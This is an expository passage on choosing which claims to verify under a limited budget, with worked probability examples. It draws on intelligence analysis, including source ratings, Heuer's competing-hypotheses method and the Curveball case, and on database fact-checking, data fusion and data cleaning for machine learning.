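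In practice, such mixed ratings are rare. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that US Army raters mostly gave matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Some matching is reasonable, since good sources tend to supply true information. But if the number nearly always matches the letter, the second rating adds little to the first.

The same person can also interpret the codes inconsistently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains reports on two camps, each report with a different rating, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. Separately, the captains assigned a probability to each rating. In about a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's earlier choice or favored neither camp.

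Irwin and Mandel reviewed this research in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019) and in work for SAS-114, a NATO research group on uncertainty in intelligence. They argue that the scales hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it. The code doesn't define how often a "usually reliable" source has to be right, and B2 is a popular rating partly because it sounds positive without sounding naive. They recommend that analysts state the probability that a piece of information is accurate, work more closely with the people who collect it, and revise that probability as new information arrives.

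Another problem is that the number mixes the report with other evidence. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2, and two independent reports are each three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. Together they raise the probability to 0.69. But if an analyst doubles the first report's ratio from three to six because the second report confirms it, and then counts the second report as well, the same confirmation is counted twice and the probability comes out at 0.82.

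*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a formal procedure that starts with a report's credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability, which is closer to how officers seem to use the scales. This could make ratings more consistent, but an analyst would still need to know where each report came from.

### Reports with a shared origin

Suppose again that a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.2, and that the decision maker should act on it only if the probability exceeds 0.6. Three reports support it, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 4. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by three, giving 27 to 4, or a probability of 0.87. If all three repeat the same informant, they count as one report, and the odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of 0.43.

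| Origin of the three reports | Probability of the hypothesis | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 0.87 | Yes |
| Two from one source, one separate | 0.69 | Yes |
| All from one source | 0.43 | No |

Learning where the reports came from can therefore reverse the decision, even without new evidence about the hypothesis itself. To value this check, suppose that acting gains 10 if the hypothesis is true and loses 15 if it is false, which gives the threshold of 0.6, and that the reports are equally likely to have three separate sources or just one. The probability of the hypothesis is then 0.65, so the decision maker would act if they did not check. If a check shows that the reports have one source, the decision maker does not act and avoids an expected loss of 4.29. This happens half the time, so the check is worth about 2.1.

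A 50% chance of a shared origin is plausible because agreement is itself a sign of one. Suppose a source would report in favor of the hypothesis 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Three separate sources would then all report in favor only about 5% of the time, compared with 28% for three copies of one report. An analyst who started with a 15% chance of a shared origin should raise it to about 50% after seeing that all three agree.

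By contrast, suppose a fourth report says that the country has bought steel tanks, which it would be equally likely to buy for a weapons program or a brewery. Confirming or disproving the purchase would leave the probability at 0.65, so checking the report would not help with the decision, however doubtful the report is.

Tracing a report's origin can be harder than confirming a purchase, because intelligence services hide their sources' identities, even from their own analysts. Two agencies may unknowingly pass on the same informant's story, each describing the informant differently.

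### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known attempt to make analysts look for evidence that separates hypotheses comes from Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book on the psychology of intelligence, sets out a procedure with eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each.
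3. Make a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and judge how each item bears on each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and remove evidence that doesn't help to separate them.
5. Draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses rather than prove them.
6. Ask how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence, and what would follow if they were wrong.
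7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favorite.
8. Say what future events would show that the conclusion is changing.

Evidence is *diagnostic* if it is more likely under some hypotheses than under others. Heuer's example is a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Working across the table one item at a time makes undiagnostic evidence easier to notice, because an item that fits every hypothesis has the same entry across its row.

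The sixth step comes closest to choosing which items to check. Heuer suggests going back to the original material behind the most important items instead of relying on someone else's interpretation. In the example of shared origin, an analyst who tried counting the three reports as one would find that the conclusion no longer held.

The fifth step is harder to defend because common versions of the method score each hypothesis only by the evidence against it. Suppose four items are each 90% likely under hypothesis A and 30% likely under B, and the analyst marks them as consistent with A and neutral for B. A fifth item is 10% likely under A and 30% likely under B, so it counts against A. The method ranks B first because no item counts against it. But if the items are independent, together they favor A by 27 to 1. Dhami et al. (2019) add that the method can also depart from Bayes' theorem when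 some hypotheses start out much more likely than others.

Controlled tests have given little support to Heuer's claim that the method is "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned half of a group of 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use it. All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. Those using the method were no more accurate than the others and were less likely to take the sizes of the tribes into account. The comparison is limited because 80% of the other group put the data into a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained group counted supporting evidence despite their instructions. The study is therefore mainly a test of the training, not of the method when followed exactly.

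*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* made the task more realistic by using evidence that varied in the reliability of its source and the credibility of its content. Again, the method didn't improve people's probability judgments.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, came closer to testing budgeted checking. The researchers gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and let them choose six of 24 questions. Students who had learned the method chose mostly questions that could count against the suspect's guilt, but so did students who had only read about biases in general. Only about a third of the students who had learned the method said they had used its table, so the result is weak evidence about how well the table works.

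None of these experiments tests the sixth step on its own. Their results are a good reason not to treat the method's scores as probabilities, but an analyst can ask which items the conclusion depends on without using the scores.

### The horse-race study

Heuer also warned that more information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. His main example is an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Each chose the facts they would most like to have from a list of 88, such as the weight a horse would carry or its record over the past year. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with the horses' names removed, first with their five most important facts, then with 10, 20 and 40.

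With more facts, their average accuracy stayed the same. Three became less accurate, two more accurate, and three didn't change. But all eight became more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their accuracy with five facts, but with more they were overconfident.

The handicappers had picked their most useful facts first, so diminishing returns would predict small gains from the rest. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because an analyst in the earlier example whose evidence supports a probability of 0.5 might raise that estimate above 0.6 after reading another 30 reports that add nothing. Eight people predicting races are a small basis for conclusions about intelligence, though, and an analyst doesn't always know at the start which facts are most useful.

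Heuer distinguishes extra detail from corrections to information a judgment already depends on, such as learning that a horse will carry 106 pounds instead of 110. He expects corrections to important facts to improve accuracy, so someone with ten spare hours may do better to verify the five facts already in use than to collect 35 more.

### Curveball

One thoroughly documented failure to check a source is the case of Curveball, the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany. In its March 2005 report, the presidential commission on US intelligence about weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission) described how his claims reached the highest level of government.

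Curveball said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile facilities and that he had worked on them. A foreign intelligence service, which later accounts identify as Germany's, questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In 2000 and 2001, the DIA sent out almost 100 reports based on his statements. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations Security Council.

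The commission found that almost all the information about the mobile facilities came from Curveball. A few other people had reported something similar, and Powell referred to several sources. But the DIA had already concluded in May 2002 that one of these sources, a defector linked to an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. The DIA had issued a warning but had not withdrawn his report, so analysts kept using it.

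The foreign service didn't let American intelligence officers question Curveball. The only American known to have met him before the war was a doctor working with the CIA, who examined him in May 2000. The doctor thought Curveball might have a hangover and was surprised that he spoke good English, because the foreign service had said he spoke none.

Several checks were missing or incomplete:

- **The source's honesty.** The DIA's collectors didn't try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. They regarded this as the analysts' job, while the analysts relied on the collectors and were impressed by how detailed and technically plausible the reports were.
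- **Direct access.** In the fall of 2002, a senior CIA operations officer asked the foreign service for a meeting with Curveball. Its representative advised against it, saying that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The CIA didn't obtain access before the war.
- **Satellite images.** Curveball described vehicles passing through a building at a particular site, but images showed a wall in the way. Analysts attributed the mismatch to Iraqi deception instead of treating it as evidence against him.

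A second foreign service also warned the CIA in 2002 that some of Curveball's behavior was typical of fabricators, although it thought much of his reporting was probably true. About a week before Powell's speech, a CIA station reported that the service handling Curveball couldn't verify his information. CIA operations officers told the commission that they had passed their doubts to senior officials, who denied this or said they didn't remember it.

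After the invasion, investigators in Iraq found that Curveball had been fired in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the facilities. He had also been abroad during an accident he claimed to have witnessed. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the contradictions. The agency withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011, he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

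#### What a calculation would have recommended

A fair calculation can use only what people knew in 2002, so it can't assume that Curveball was lying. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government is 85% sure of a claim like his and is deciding whether to make it in public. Making the claim gains 10 if it is true and loses 30 if it is false, so the government should make it only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true.

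Without a check, making the claim has an expected payoff of 4. Suppose that an interview would raise serious doubts about 60% of false claims but also about 10% of true ones. If it raised such doubts, the probability that the claim is true would fall to 49%, and the government should stay silent. The interview would prevent an expected loss of 2.7 from false claims and give up an expected gain of 0.85 from true ones, so it is worth 1.85, almost half the expected payoff of making the claim without a check.

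The recommendation doesn't depend much on the exact figure of 85%. With these error rates, the interview is useful to anyone between about 57% and 95% sure. Someone more certain than that would make the claim even after a bad interview. The analysts were very confident, but largely because of the source in question, and almost 100 reports from one person provided no more independent confirmation than three would have.

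Hindsight can still distort the calculation by making an earlier interview seem more useful than it would have been. By 2004, the CIA could confront Curveball with evidence from Iraq that it could not have collected before the war. If an earlier interview would have raised doubts about only 30% of false claims, its value falls to 0.5, which might not have justified pressing an ally for access. But some checks needed nobody's permission, such as re-examining the wall in the images and checking whether the other sources were still considered honest.

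The commission also studied a case already known to be a failure, which makes every warning look more important than it did at the time. Other sources may have drunk too much and contradicted themselves but still told the truth, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how strongly this behavior pointed to a lie. A stronger argument for a check is that one person supplied almost all the evidence and no American intelligence officer had questioned him.

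The value of a check also depends on which decision it could affect. According to a 2004 report by the Senate Intelligence Committee, the doctor raised his concerns again just before Powell's speech, and a CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. If that was right, checking Curveball's claims could not have changed the decision to go to war, but it could still have changed what Powell told the Security Council.

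### More messages than analysts can read

Curveball's reports were few enough for analysts to read them all, but with intercepted communications, analysts must first choose which messages to open. In *Finding the Needles in the Haystack* (2016), Dimitrov, Kress and Nevo model this as a search through a network of people, some of them adversaries but most harmless. An intelligence officer reads one message at a time and learns whether it is relevant. The result also changes the officer's beliefs about the two people involved and others connected to them, so it affects which message to read next.

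The officer has to balance reading the messages that currently look most relevant against learning about unfamiliar parts of the network. Suppose each message from known suspects has a 20% chance of being relevant. A new pair of people has a 20% chance of being adversaries, in which case half of their messages are relevant; otherwise, none are. The pair's first message therefore has only a 10% chance of being relevant, and a greedy rule would leave it unread. But if that message is relevant, each of the pair's other messages has a 50% chance of being relevant.

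If the officer has time for ten messages and reads only the known suspects' messages, he or she finds two relevant ones on average. An officer who starts with the new pair, and returns to the suspects if the first message is irrelevant, finds about 2.2. Starting with the new pair is better only when there is time for at least five messages. With less time, the officer can't make enough use of what the first message reveals.

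These models assume that the officer can recognize a relevant message after reading it. They help find reports, but the analyst still has to decide which to believe.

Security teams also have limited attention for public sources. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) asked which sources a team should follow to learn about cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They collected 54 confirmed attacks from 2010 to 2024 and 12 comparison cases, in which a serious weakness became public but no attack with practical effects was reported within 180 days. They then recorded which types of source had published something linked to each case.

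| Sources followed | Attacks covered |
|---|---|
| Research published by security companies | 77.8% |
| The same, plus US-CERT government alerts | 92.6% |
| The same two, plus the MalwareBazaar malware database | 96.3% |
| Three types of source at random, on average | 56.5% |

A greedy rule chose these sources, and an exhaustive search found no other set of the same size that covered more attacks. US-CERT covered 27.8% of attacks on its own but added only 14.8 percentage points, because security companies had already covered the rest of those attacks. Much of the advantage over random choice comes from including the companies, since any three source types that include them cover at least 77.8% of attacks. The companies count as one source type, but the category combines research from about a dozen firms.

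Ranking sources by coverage alone would favor one that flags everything. The US National Vulnerability Database had entries linked to 20% of the attacks and 92% of the comparison cases. It is useful for deciding what software to repair, but an entry there is poor evidence that an attack is coming. The difference is partly due to the study's design, because most of the comparison cases were published vulnerabilities. Six other types of source, including US-CERT, had nothing linked to any comparison case, but with only 12 such cases, their true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 22%.

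Emeksiz and colleagues counted an attack as covered by a source even if the source published only afterward. Leaving out those later publications changed the main figures only modestly. Among the signals that appeared by the day of the attack, the median came 23 days before it. Every attack in the collection had at least one such signal, so the percentages don't apply to attacks that came without public warning. The study measured whether a source published something relevant, not whether a team could have verified it in time.

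### Can anyone put numbers on this?

Many analysts would object that the calculations in this section need numbers nobody has. A tax agency can estimate a prior from thousands of audits, but analysts assessing Iraq's weapons program in 2002 had only one case. Payoffs are no easier to estimate, since they may include lives, alliances and the risk of war. Analysts are also supposed to leave policy to others, so it isn't their place to decide how bad a false alarm would be.

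Avoiding numbers doesn't remove the judgments, however. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's office for national estimates, once asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in an estimate they had all approved. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If action is justified above 60%, they would have disagreed about whether to act.

There is also evidence that analysts can give useful probabilities for one-off events. Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian strategic intelligence analysts with the outcomes. The forecasts were very good at distinguishing events that occurred from those that didn't, and their main fault was underconfidence. This supports using analysts' probabilities as priors, although forecasting events whose outcomes become known may be easier than making judgments about a hidden weapons program.

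Rough ranges are often enough to choose a check. In the Curveball example, an official who couldn't say whether the claim was 65% or 90% likely would still have had reason to want the interview. But ranges don't help with a hypothesis that nobody has listed. Analysts in 2002 gave little thought to the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and was still behaving as if it had something to hide. An adversary can also prepare a false source to pass the expected checks, which makes the estimated error rates of those checks too low.

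Analysts can leave the payoffs to the decision-makers. They can report that the probability is 0.87 if three reports are independent and 0.43 if they share an origin, and say how long it would take to find out which is true. A minister who would act at 0.87 but not at 0.43 then has a reason to wait for the answer, without having to assign a numerical value to a war.

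## Data cleaning and fact-checking

Intelligence analysts often can't say exactly how much a report should affect their conclusion. This is easier with a database, because a query's answer is a known function of the stored values. Any value or row may be wrong, and *cleaning* it means checking it and correcting any error, which takes effort. The goal is a reliable answer to the query, so values that can't affect the answer don't need cleaning.

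### Reducing uncertainty or seeking a refutation

In *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking*, Sintos, Agarwal and Yang (2019) study a fact-checker who can check only some of the numbers behind a claim. In their example, someone blames a city's current leaders for a rise of more than 300 crimes in 2018.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded crimes | 9,010 | 9,275 | 9,300 | 9,125 | 9,430 |
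| Change from the year before | | +265 | +25 | −175 | +305 |

Checking the figures for 2017 and 2018 would show whether the claim is correct. But the claim also suggests that such a rise is unusual, which depends on the other years. If the true figure for 2015 were 9,315, crime would have risen by 305 that year too, under the previous leaders. Someone who wants to rebut the claim would therefore check 2015, but a different choice might be better for finding out how unusual the rise was.

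Let $u$ be the recorded values, $X$ the true ones and $f$ the quantity of interest, such as the size of the rise or the number of other years with a rise at least as large. The fact-checker picks a set $T$ of values to check within the budget, and $\bar T$ is the set of unchecked values. To reduce uncertainty, the fact-checker minimizes the variance that will remain on average:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{X_T}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(X) \mid X_T)\big].$$

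To find a refutation, the fact-checker instead maximizes the chance that $f$ will fall by more than some amount $\tau$, with the unchecked values left as recorded:

$$\max_T\ \Pr\big[f(X) < f(u) - \tau \mid X_{\bar T} = u_{\bar T}\big].$$

A case with two values shows that these aims can conflict. The true value of $X_1$ is equally likely to be 0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 or 2, and that of $X_2$ is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 5/3. The two are independent, and both are recorded as 1. The claim is that they add up to 2, and a total below 17/12 (about 1.42) would refute it. The budget allows one check.

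| Value checked | Variance left in the total | Chance of a refutation |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 8/27, or about 0.30 | 1/5 |
| $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1/3 |

$X_1$ is the better choice for the first aim, because its variance is 1/2 and that of $X_2$ is 8/27. $X_2$ is the better choice for the second aim, because checking it with $X_1$ left at 1 gives a total below 17/12 one time in three, while checking $X_1$ with $X_2$ left at 1 does so one time in five. In each case, only the lowest possible value gives such a total. The second choice also depends on the threshold. If any total below 1.6 counted as a refutation, checking $X_1$ would succeed two times in five and would be the better choice for both aims.

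### The weight of each value

Many claims are linear, meaning that $f(X) = b + \sum_i a_i X_i$. A claim that compares two periods, for instance, adds the numbers from one and subtracts those from the other. The variance of such a sum is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_i a_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j \operatorname{Cov}(X_i, X_j).$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero. Checking value $i$ turns $X_i$ into a known constant and removes its term, so the check reduces the variance by $a_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_i)$. Checking a number with a standard deviation of 10 that counts twice reduces it by 4 × 100 = 400, while checking one with a standard deviation of 15 that counts once reduces it by 225, so it is better to check the less uncertain number.

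Sintos and colleagues state this result for uncorrelated errors, but it needs a slightly stronger assumption. If $X_1$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and $X_2$ is its square, the two are uncorrelated, yet checking $X_1$ also reveals $X_2$. If the errors are independent, checking one value reveals nothing about the others, and the fact-checker faces an ordinary knapsack problem with a fixed benefit and cost for each value.

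The two aims coincide for linear claims if the errors in the recorded values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Checking a set $T$ then changes the calculated answer by a random amount with mean zero and variance $\sum_{i \in T} a_i^2 \operatorname{Var}(X_i)$. A larger variance makes a fall of more than $\tau$ more likely, so the checks that remove the most uncertainty are also the most likely to refute the claim.

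The paper extends this theorem to correlated errors, but under its own definitions the extension fails in some cases. Suppose the claim is a sum of three numbers, each with variance 1, and the first two have a correlation of 0.9. Checking the first reduces the variance of the sum from 4.8 to 1.19, while checking the third reduces it only to 3.8. But if the second number is held at its recorded value, the first can vary only slightly, so a fact-checker looking for a refutation would check the third.

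Questions such as "how many other years had a rise this large?" aren't linear. Sintos and colleagues prove that, for any $f$ with independent inputs, linear or not, a check removes at least as much expected variance when it is added to a larger set of checks. Returns therefore never diminish, so the usual guarantee for greedy rules doesn't apply.

### How well the choices worked

The greedy rule still did well in their tests. One test used Rudy Giuliani's claim about the rise in adoptions in New York City while he was mayor. The researchers asked whether the claim was fair, meaning that similar comparisons between other periods would give about the same result on average. The checks chosen by the rule cost 3% as much as checking everything and reduced the variance by a factor of 2.8, almost as much as the best possible set of checks. The adoption figures were real, but the researchers made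 up the error sizes and the costs of the checks.

Another test used US injury statistics, which come with published error estimates. The task was to count how many other periods had totals at least as low as the one in the claim, and the correct count was five. With a budget of a fifth of the full cost, the greedy rule gave an estimate of 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A simpler rule, which checked the numbers with the highest variance per unit of cost, gave 3.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

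Looking for a refutation could use even less of the budget. In one simulated case, the recorded data supported a claim that firearm injuries were at their lowest in recent history, but the true data didn't. A greedy rule designed to find a refutation needed 7% of the budget to have a more than 98% chance of finding one, while the simpler rule needed 74%.

### The danger of selective checking

A fact-checker who looks only for refutations can make a fair claim look exaggerated. Suppose a claim adds two recorded numbers, 110 and 90, to get 200. Each number's true value is 100 on average, so the claim is right on average. Checking only the first number lowers the total to 190 on average, because it corrects the overstatement in the first number but not the understatement in the second.

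Sintos and colleagues saw this behavior in a simulation where the recorded values were no longer centered on the true ones. The rule designed to refute the claim stopped after using 48% of the budget needed to check everything, even when more was available, because any further check would have made a refutation less likely. It also did little to reduce uncertainty about whether the claim was fair.

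Selective checking can appear to refute a claim that is true. In the example with two values, suppose the fact-checker finds that $X_2$ is 1/3 and announces a total of 4/3. The true total is below 17/12 only if $X_1$ is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the announced refutation has a 40% chance of being false. The fact-checker can avoid much of this problem by using the expected value of each unchecked number instead of the recorded one, and by reporting the remaining uncertainty. In the example with 110 and 90, the total would then stay at 200 on average, whichever number the fact-checker checked.

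### Query answers as logical formulas

In other databases, the doubt is about whether whole rows are correct. Suppose an analyst wants a list of recently acquired companies and the universities their founders attended. One possible answer pairs a certain company with the University of Melbourne. Let $a$ mean that the row recording the acquisition is correct, $r_i$ that person $i$ founded the company, and $e_i$ that this person attended the university. With three possible founders, the answer is correct if and only if

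$$(a \land r_1 \land e_1) \lor (a \land r_2 \land e_2) \lor (a \land r_3 \land e_3),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". If $a$ is false, one check disproves the answer, along with every other answer about the same company. If $a$ is true, the analyst needs one founder for whom both remaining rows are correct. Once the analyst finds one, the rows about the other founders no longer matter for this answer.

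*Query-Guided Resolution in Uncertain Databases* (Drien, Freiman and colleagues, 2023) uses such formulas to settle every answer with as few checks as possible. This is the certainty version of the problem, and the paper assumes that checks are always correct. One of its rules alternates between trying to disprove answers and trying to prove them. To disprove answers, it multiplies the chance that a row is wrong by the number of combinations that would then fail, and checks the row with the highest result. To prove answers, it finds a combination that has few rows and is likely to be entirely correct, then checks the row in it that is most likely to be wrong. Another rule estimates how much each check would simplify the formulas.

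The rules need a probability that each row is correct. A program learns these probabilities from earlier checks, using information such as the website a row came from. It also favors checks that would improve its later predictions.

Finding the best order of checks is hard because one row can affect many answers. Suppose nearly every row is wrong and each answer depends on two rows. Then the quickest way to disprove all the answers is to check the smallest set of rows that includes at least one from each pair, and finding that set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

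The table gives the average number of checks needed to settle all the answers to three queries. The business data were synthetic. The web facts came from NELL, a database that a program built from websites, and people had labeled the facts as correct or incorrect.

| Query | Relevant rows | Random order | Rows in the most combinations first | Formula simplification with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
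| Business data | 68,797 | 2,308 | 355 | 279 |
| Web facts, larger query | 1,991 | 1,615 | 1,205 | 966 |
| Web facts, smaller query | 232 | 227 | 154 | 138 |

Most of the reduction in checking on the business data came from ignoring rows that no longer mattered and starting with rows that many answers shared. Neither step requires probabilities. The reduction was smaller on the web facts, where the best method still checked about half or more of the relevant rows. Choosing rows only to improve the program's predictions was little better than random checking on two queries and worse on the third.

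### Conflicting sources

When sources disagree about a fact, a *data fusion* program estimates how accurate each source is and which claims are true. It rates a claim as more likely to be true if accurate sources make it, and rates a source as more accurate if its claims seem true. Checking one fact can therefore change the program's conclusions about many others.

Pradhan, Bykau and Prabhakar (2017), in *Staging User Feedback toward Rapid Conflict Resolution in Data Fusion*, use the value of perfect information to decide which facts an expert should check. They choose the check with the largest expected fall in entropy across all the facts. Ideally, they would choose the one that most increases the number of correct conclusions, but that increase can't be calculated without knowing which conclusions are correct.

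In the paper's example, four websites disagree about the directors of animated films. The program's estimate is least certain for *Minions*, and checking that film would reduce total entropy from 0.437 to an expected 0.052. Checking *Zootopia* would reduce it only to 0.262. In this case, this method and a simpler one that checks the least certain fact would both choose *Minions*.

The example also shows how a perfect check can make other conclusions worse. The next table gives the probability the program assigns to each film's correct director, before and after an expert confirms that Howard directed *Zootopia*.

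| Film | Correct director | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zootopia* | Howard | 0 | 1 |
| *Kung Fu Panda* | Stevenson | 0.015 | 0.082 |
| *Inside Out* | Docter | 0.999 | 0.045 |
| *Finding Dory* | Stanton | 1 | 1 |
| *Minions* | Coffin | 0.921 | 0.004 |
| *Rio* | Saldanha | 0.985 | 0.918 |

The program starts with four of the six directors right and ends with three. Only one website had listed Howard, so the program now gives that website more weight, even on films where the website is wrong. Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees a benefit only on average, and that average is calculated from the program's own probabilities, which gave Howard a probability of zero.

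In tests on book authors and flight times, the method still brought the program's conclusions closer to the truth than checking the least certain facts did. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the least certain facts often have few connections to others, so checking them does little to resolve other facts. The exact calculation took 90 seconds per choice on one day of flight data, while an approximation took 4.4 seconds and chose at least as well. The benefit depended on good answers from the expert. On the book data, when the program assigned only 80% confidence to each answer, checking more than about 8% of the facts made its conclusions worse.

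### When the checks leave wrong labels

Fact-checkers, crowd workers and AI models all make mistakes when they label rows as correct or incorrect. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) measures how much these mistakes could affect a query's answers, using only the error rate of each label and no prior for the rows themselves.

For every combination of true and false rows that would make the answer's label wrong, they calculate how likely the verifier would have been to produce the labels it did. Their *maximal error score* is the highest of these likelihoods.

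Suppose ten rows each list a different company as founded by the same person, and each row's label has a 20% error rate. If all ten rows are labeled correct, the conclusion that this person founded a company is wrong only if all ten labels are wrong, so the score is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. If all ten are labeled incorrect, one wrong label is enough to overturn the conclusion that the person founded none of them, and the score is $0.2 \times 0.8^9$, or about 0.027.

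The score isn't the probability that the conclusion is wrong, though Schreiber and Amsterdamer describe a low score as a strong guarantee of reliability. In the second case, if each row had a 50% chance of being correct before labeling, there is an 89% chance that at least one is correct and the person founded a company. If only 1% of such rows are correct, the chance is 2.5%. The score is the same under both assumptions, so it can't replace a prior probability that a row is correct.

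The score can also rise when a label becomes more reliable. Suppose an answer depends on three rows, all labeled correct. The values in the last column of the table hold if each row had an even chance of being correct beforehand.

| Error rates of the three labels | Maximal error score | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 40% | 0.224 | 66% |
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 0.288 | 57% |
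| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.081 | 27% |

At first, the worst case is that only the third label is wrong, which has a likelihood of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4. Confirming the first label raises this likelihood, and therefore the score, even though the answer is now more likely to be right. Schreiber and Amsterdamer call such rows *risky*. The risk comes from how the score works, and someone with a reasonable prior doesn't need to avoid these rows.

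Their program, MESReduce, spends a budget to lower the score by repeating these steps:

1. Find the answer with the highest score.
2. If checking a single row can safely lower that score, choose the cheapest such row. Otherwise, choose a group of rows to check together.
3. Buy more votes on those rows, or send them to a better verifier.
4. Update the labels and scores, and stop when the budget runs out or every score is low enough.

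For an answer labeled correct, the group in step 2 is the combination of rows that would prove it using the least of the checking budget. For an answer labeled incorrect, the group is a set that uses little of the budget and includes at least one row labeled incorrect from every combination that could prove the answer.

Calculating the score is easy for an answer labeled incorrect, because the program can test one combination at a time. Calculating it is NP-hard for an answer labeled correct, because the program has to find the most likely way for every combination to fail at once. Finding the smallest set of rows that would lower the score is NP-hard for both kinds of answer. But in the tests, a standard optimization program usually calculated a score in under three milliseconds.

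Three case studies ran the same query about sports teams on the NELL data. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are accepted.

| First verifier | Further checks | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that detects unusual rows | Crowd workers | 0.893 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Up to 100 crowd votes | 0.947 | 0.983 |
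| Program that detects unusual rows | Up to 100 calls to Gemini 3 Pro | 0.892 | 0.909 |

The query depended on 322 rows, so 100 calls to the stronger AI model covered less than a third of them. The accuracy gain was the smallest of the three because the program still missed the same share of correct answers.

In larger tests with simulated errors, Schreiber and Amsterdamer ran each method 100 times on each of 14 queries and compared the worst runs. MESReduce had the highest accuracy over the whole budget on eight queries and tied on two where every method scored zero. On the other four, the simple rule of checking the most widely used rows did better. MESReduce lowered the maximal error score on every query, but it was designed to do that, so the accuracy results are better evidence of its usefulness.

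### Cleaning data for machine learning

A company may want to clean data to improve the predictions of a model trained on it, rather than the answer to a query. *ActiveClean* (2016) introduced a method that alternates between cleaning and training. An analyst receives 50 records and corrects the bad ones, then the program updates the model and chooses the next 50. The analyst can stop at any time and use the current model. *A Survey on Data Cleaning Methods for Improved Machine Learning Model Performance* (2021) notes that the method works only for convex models, whose training has no misleading local optima, so it excludes most neural networks.

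CPClean, introduced in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020), looks for *certain predictions*, which stay the same however the missing data are filled in. It covers models that give a new case the most common label among the most similar past cases. Suppose a model compares applicants by age and uses only the nearest past applicant. If a new applicant is 40 and one past applicant was 41, another past applicant whose age is missing but must be over 50 can't affect the prediction, so nobody needs to look up the missing age.

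Many other methods look for the records most likely to be wrong. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) distinguishes a record's influence on the model's error on that record from its influence on the error on separate validation data. A mislabeled record often has a large influence on its own error because no similar records share its label. This makes it easy to find, but correcting it may do little to improve other predictions.

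Suppose a bank refuses loans to people whose income is below a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff that misclassifies the fewest past borrowers and places it halfway between the two nearest incomes.

| Income | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | Default | Default | Default | Repaid | Repaid | Repaid | Default |

The last record looks wrong because everyone else with an income of at least $50,000 repaid. But the cutoff is $45,000 whether or not the bank corrects it. The record at $50,000 looks ordinary, but if that borrower really defaulted, the cutoff would rise to $55,000 and everyone with an income between $45,000 and $55,000 would get a different decision. So the most suspicious record, like project C, is not worth checking, but the one at $50,000 might be.

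*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used three detectors, which agreed on 7,598 suspicious labels among 870,514 apps. Removing these apps from the training data, or reversing their labels, didn't improve the model's predictions of which apps Google would remove. This may be because they made up less than 1% of the data, or because many were difficult but correctly labeled cases that the model needed to separate the two groups. The test data probably contained the same kinds of error as the training data, which could have hidden a real improvement.

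Cleaning can help much more when errors are common and large. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives an example using properties of materials that a program had extracted from scientific papers. Adding errors to 15% of the records raised a model's average prediction error from 0.132 to 0.175, on a scale where 1 means a factor of ten. Cleaning brought it back down to 0.136. When there were no errors to find, the cleaning program still flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them raised the prediction error to 0.139.

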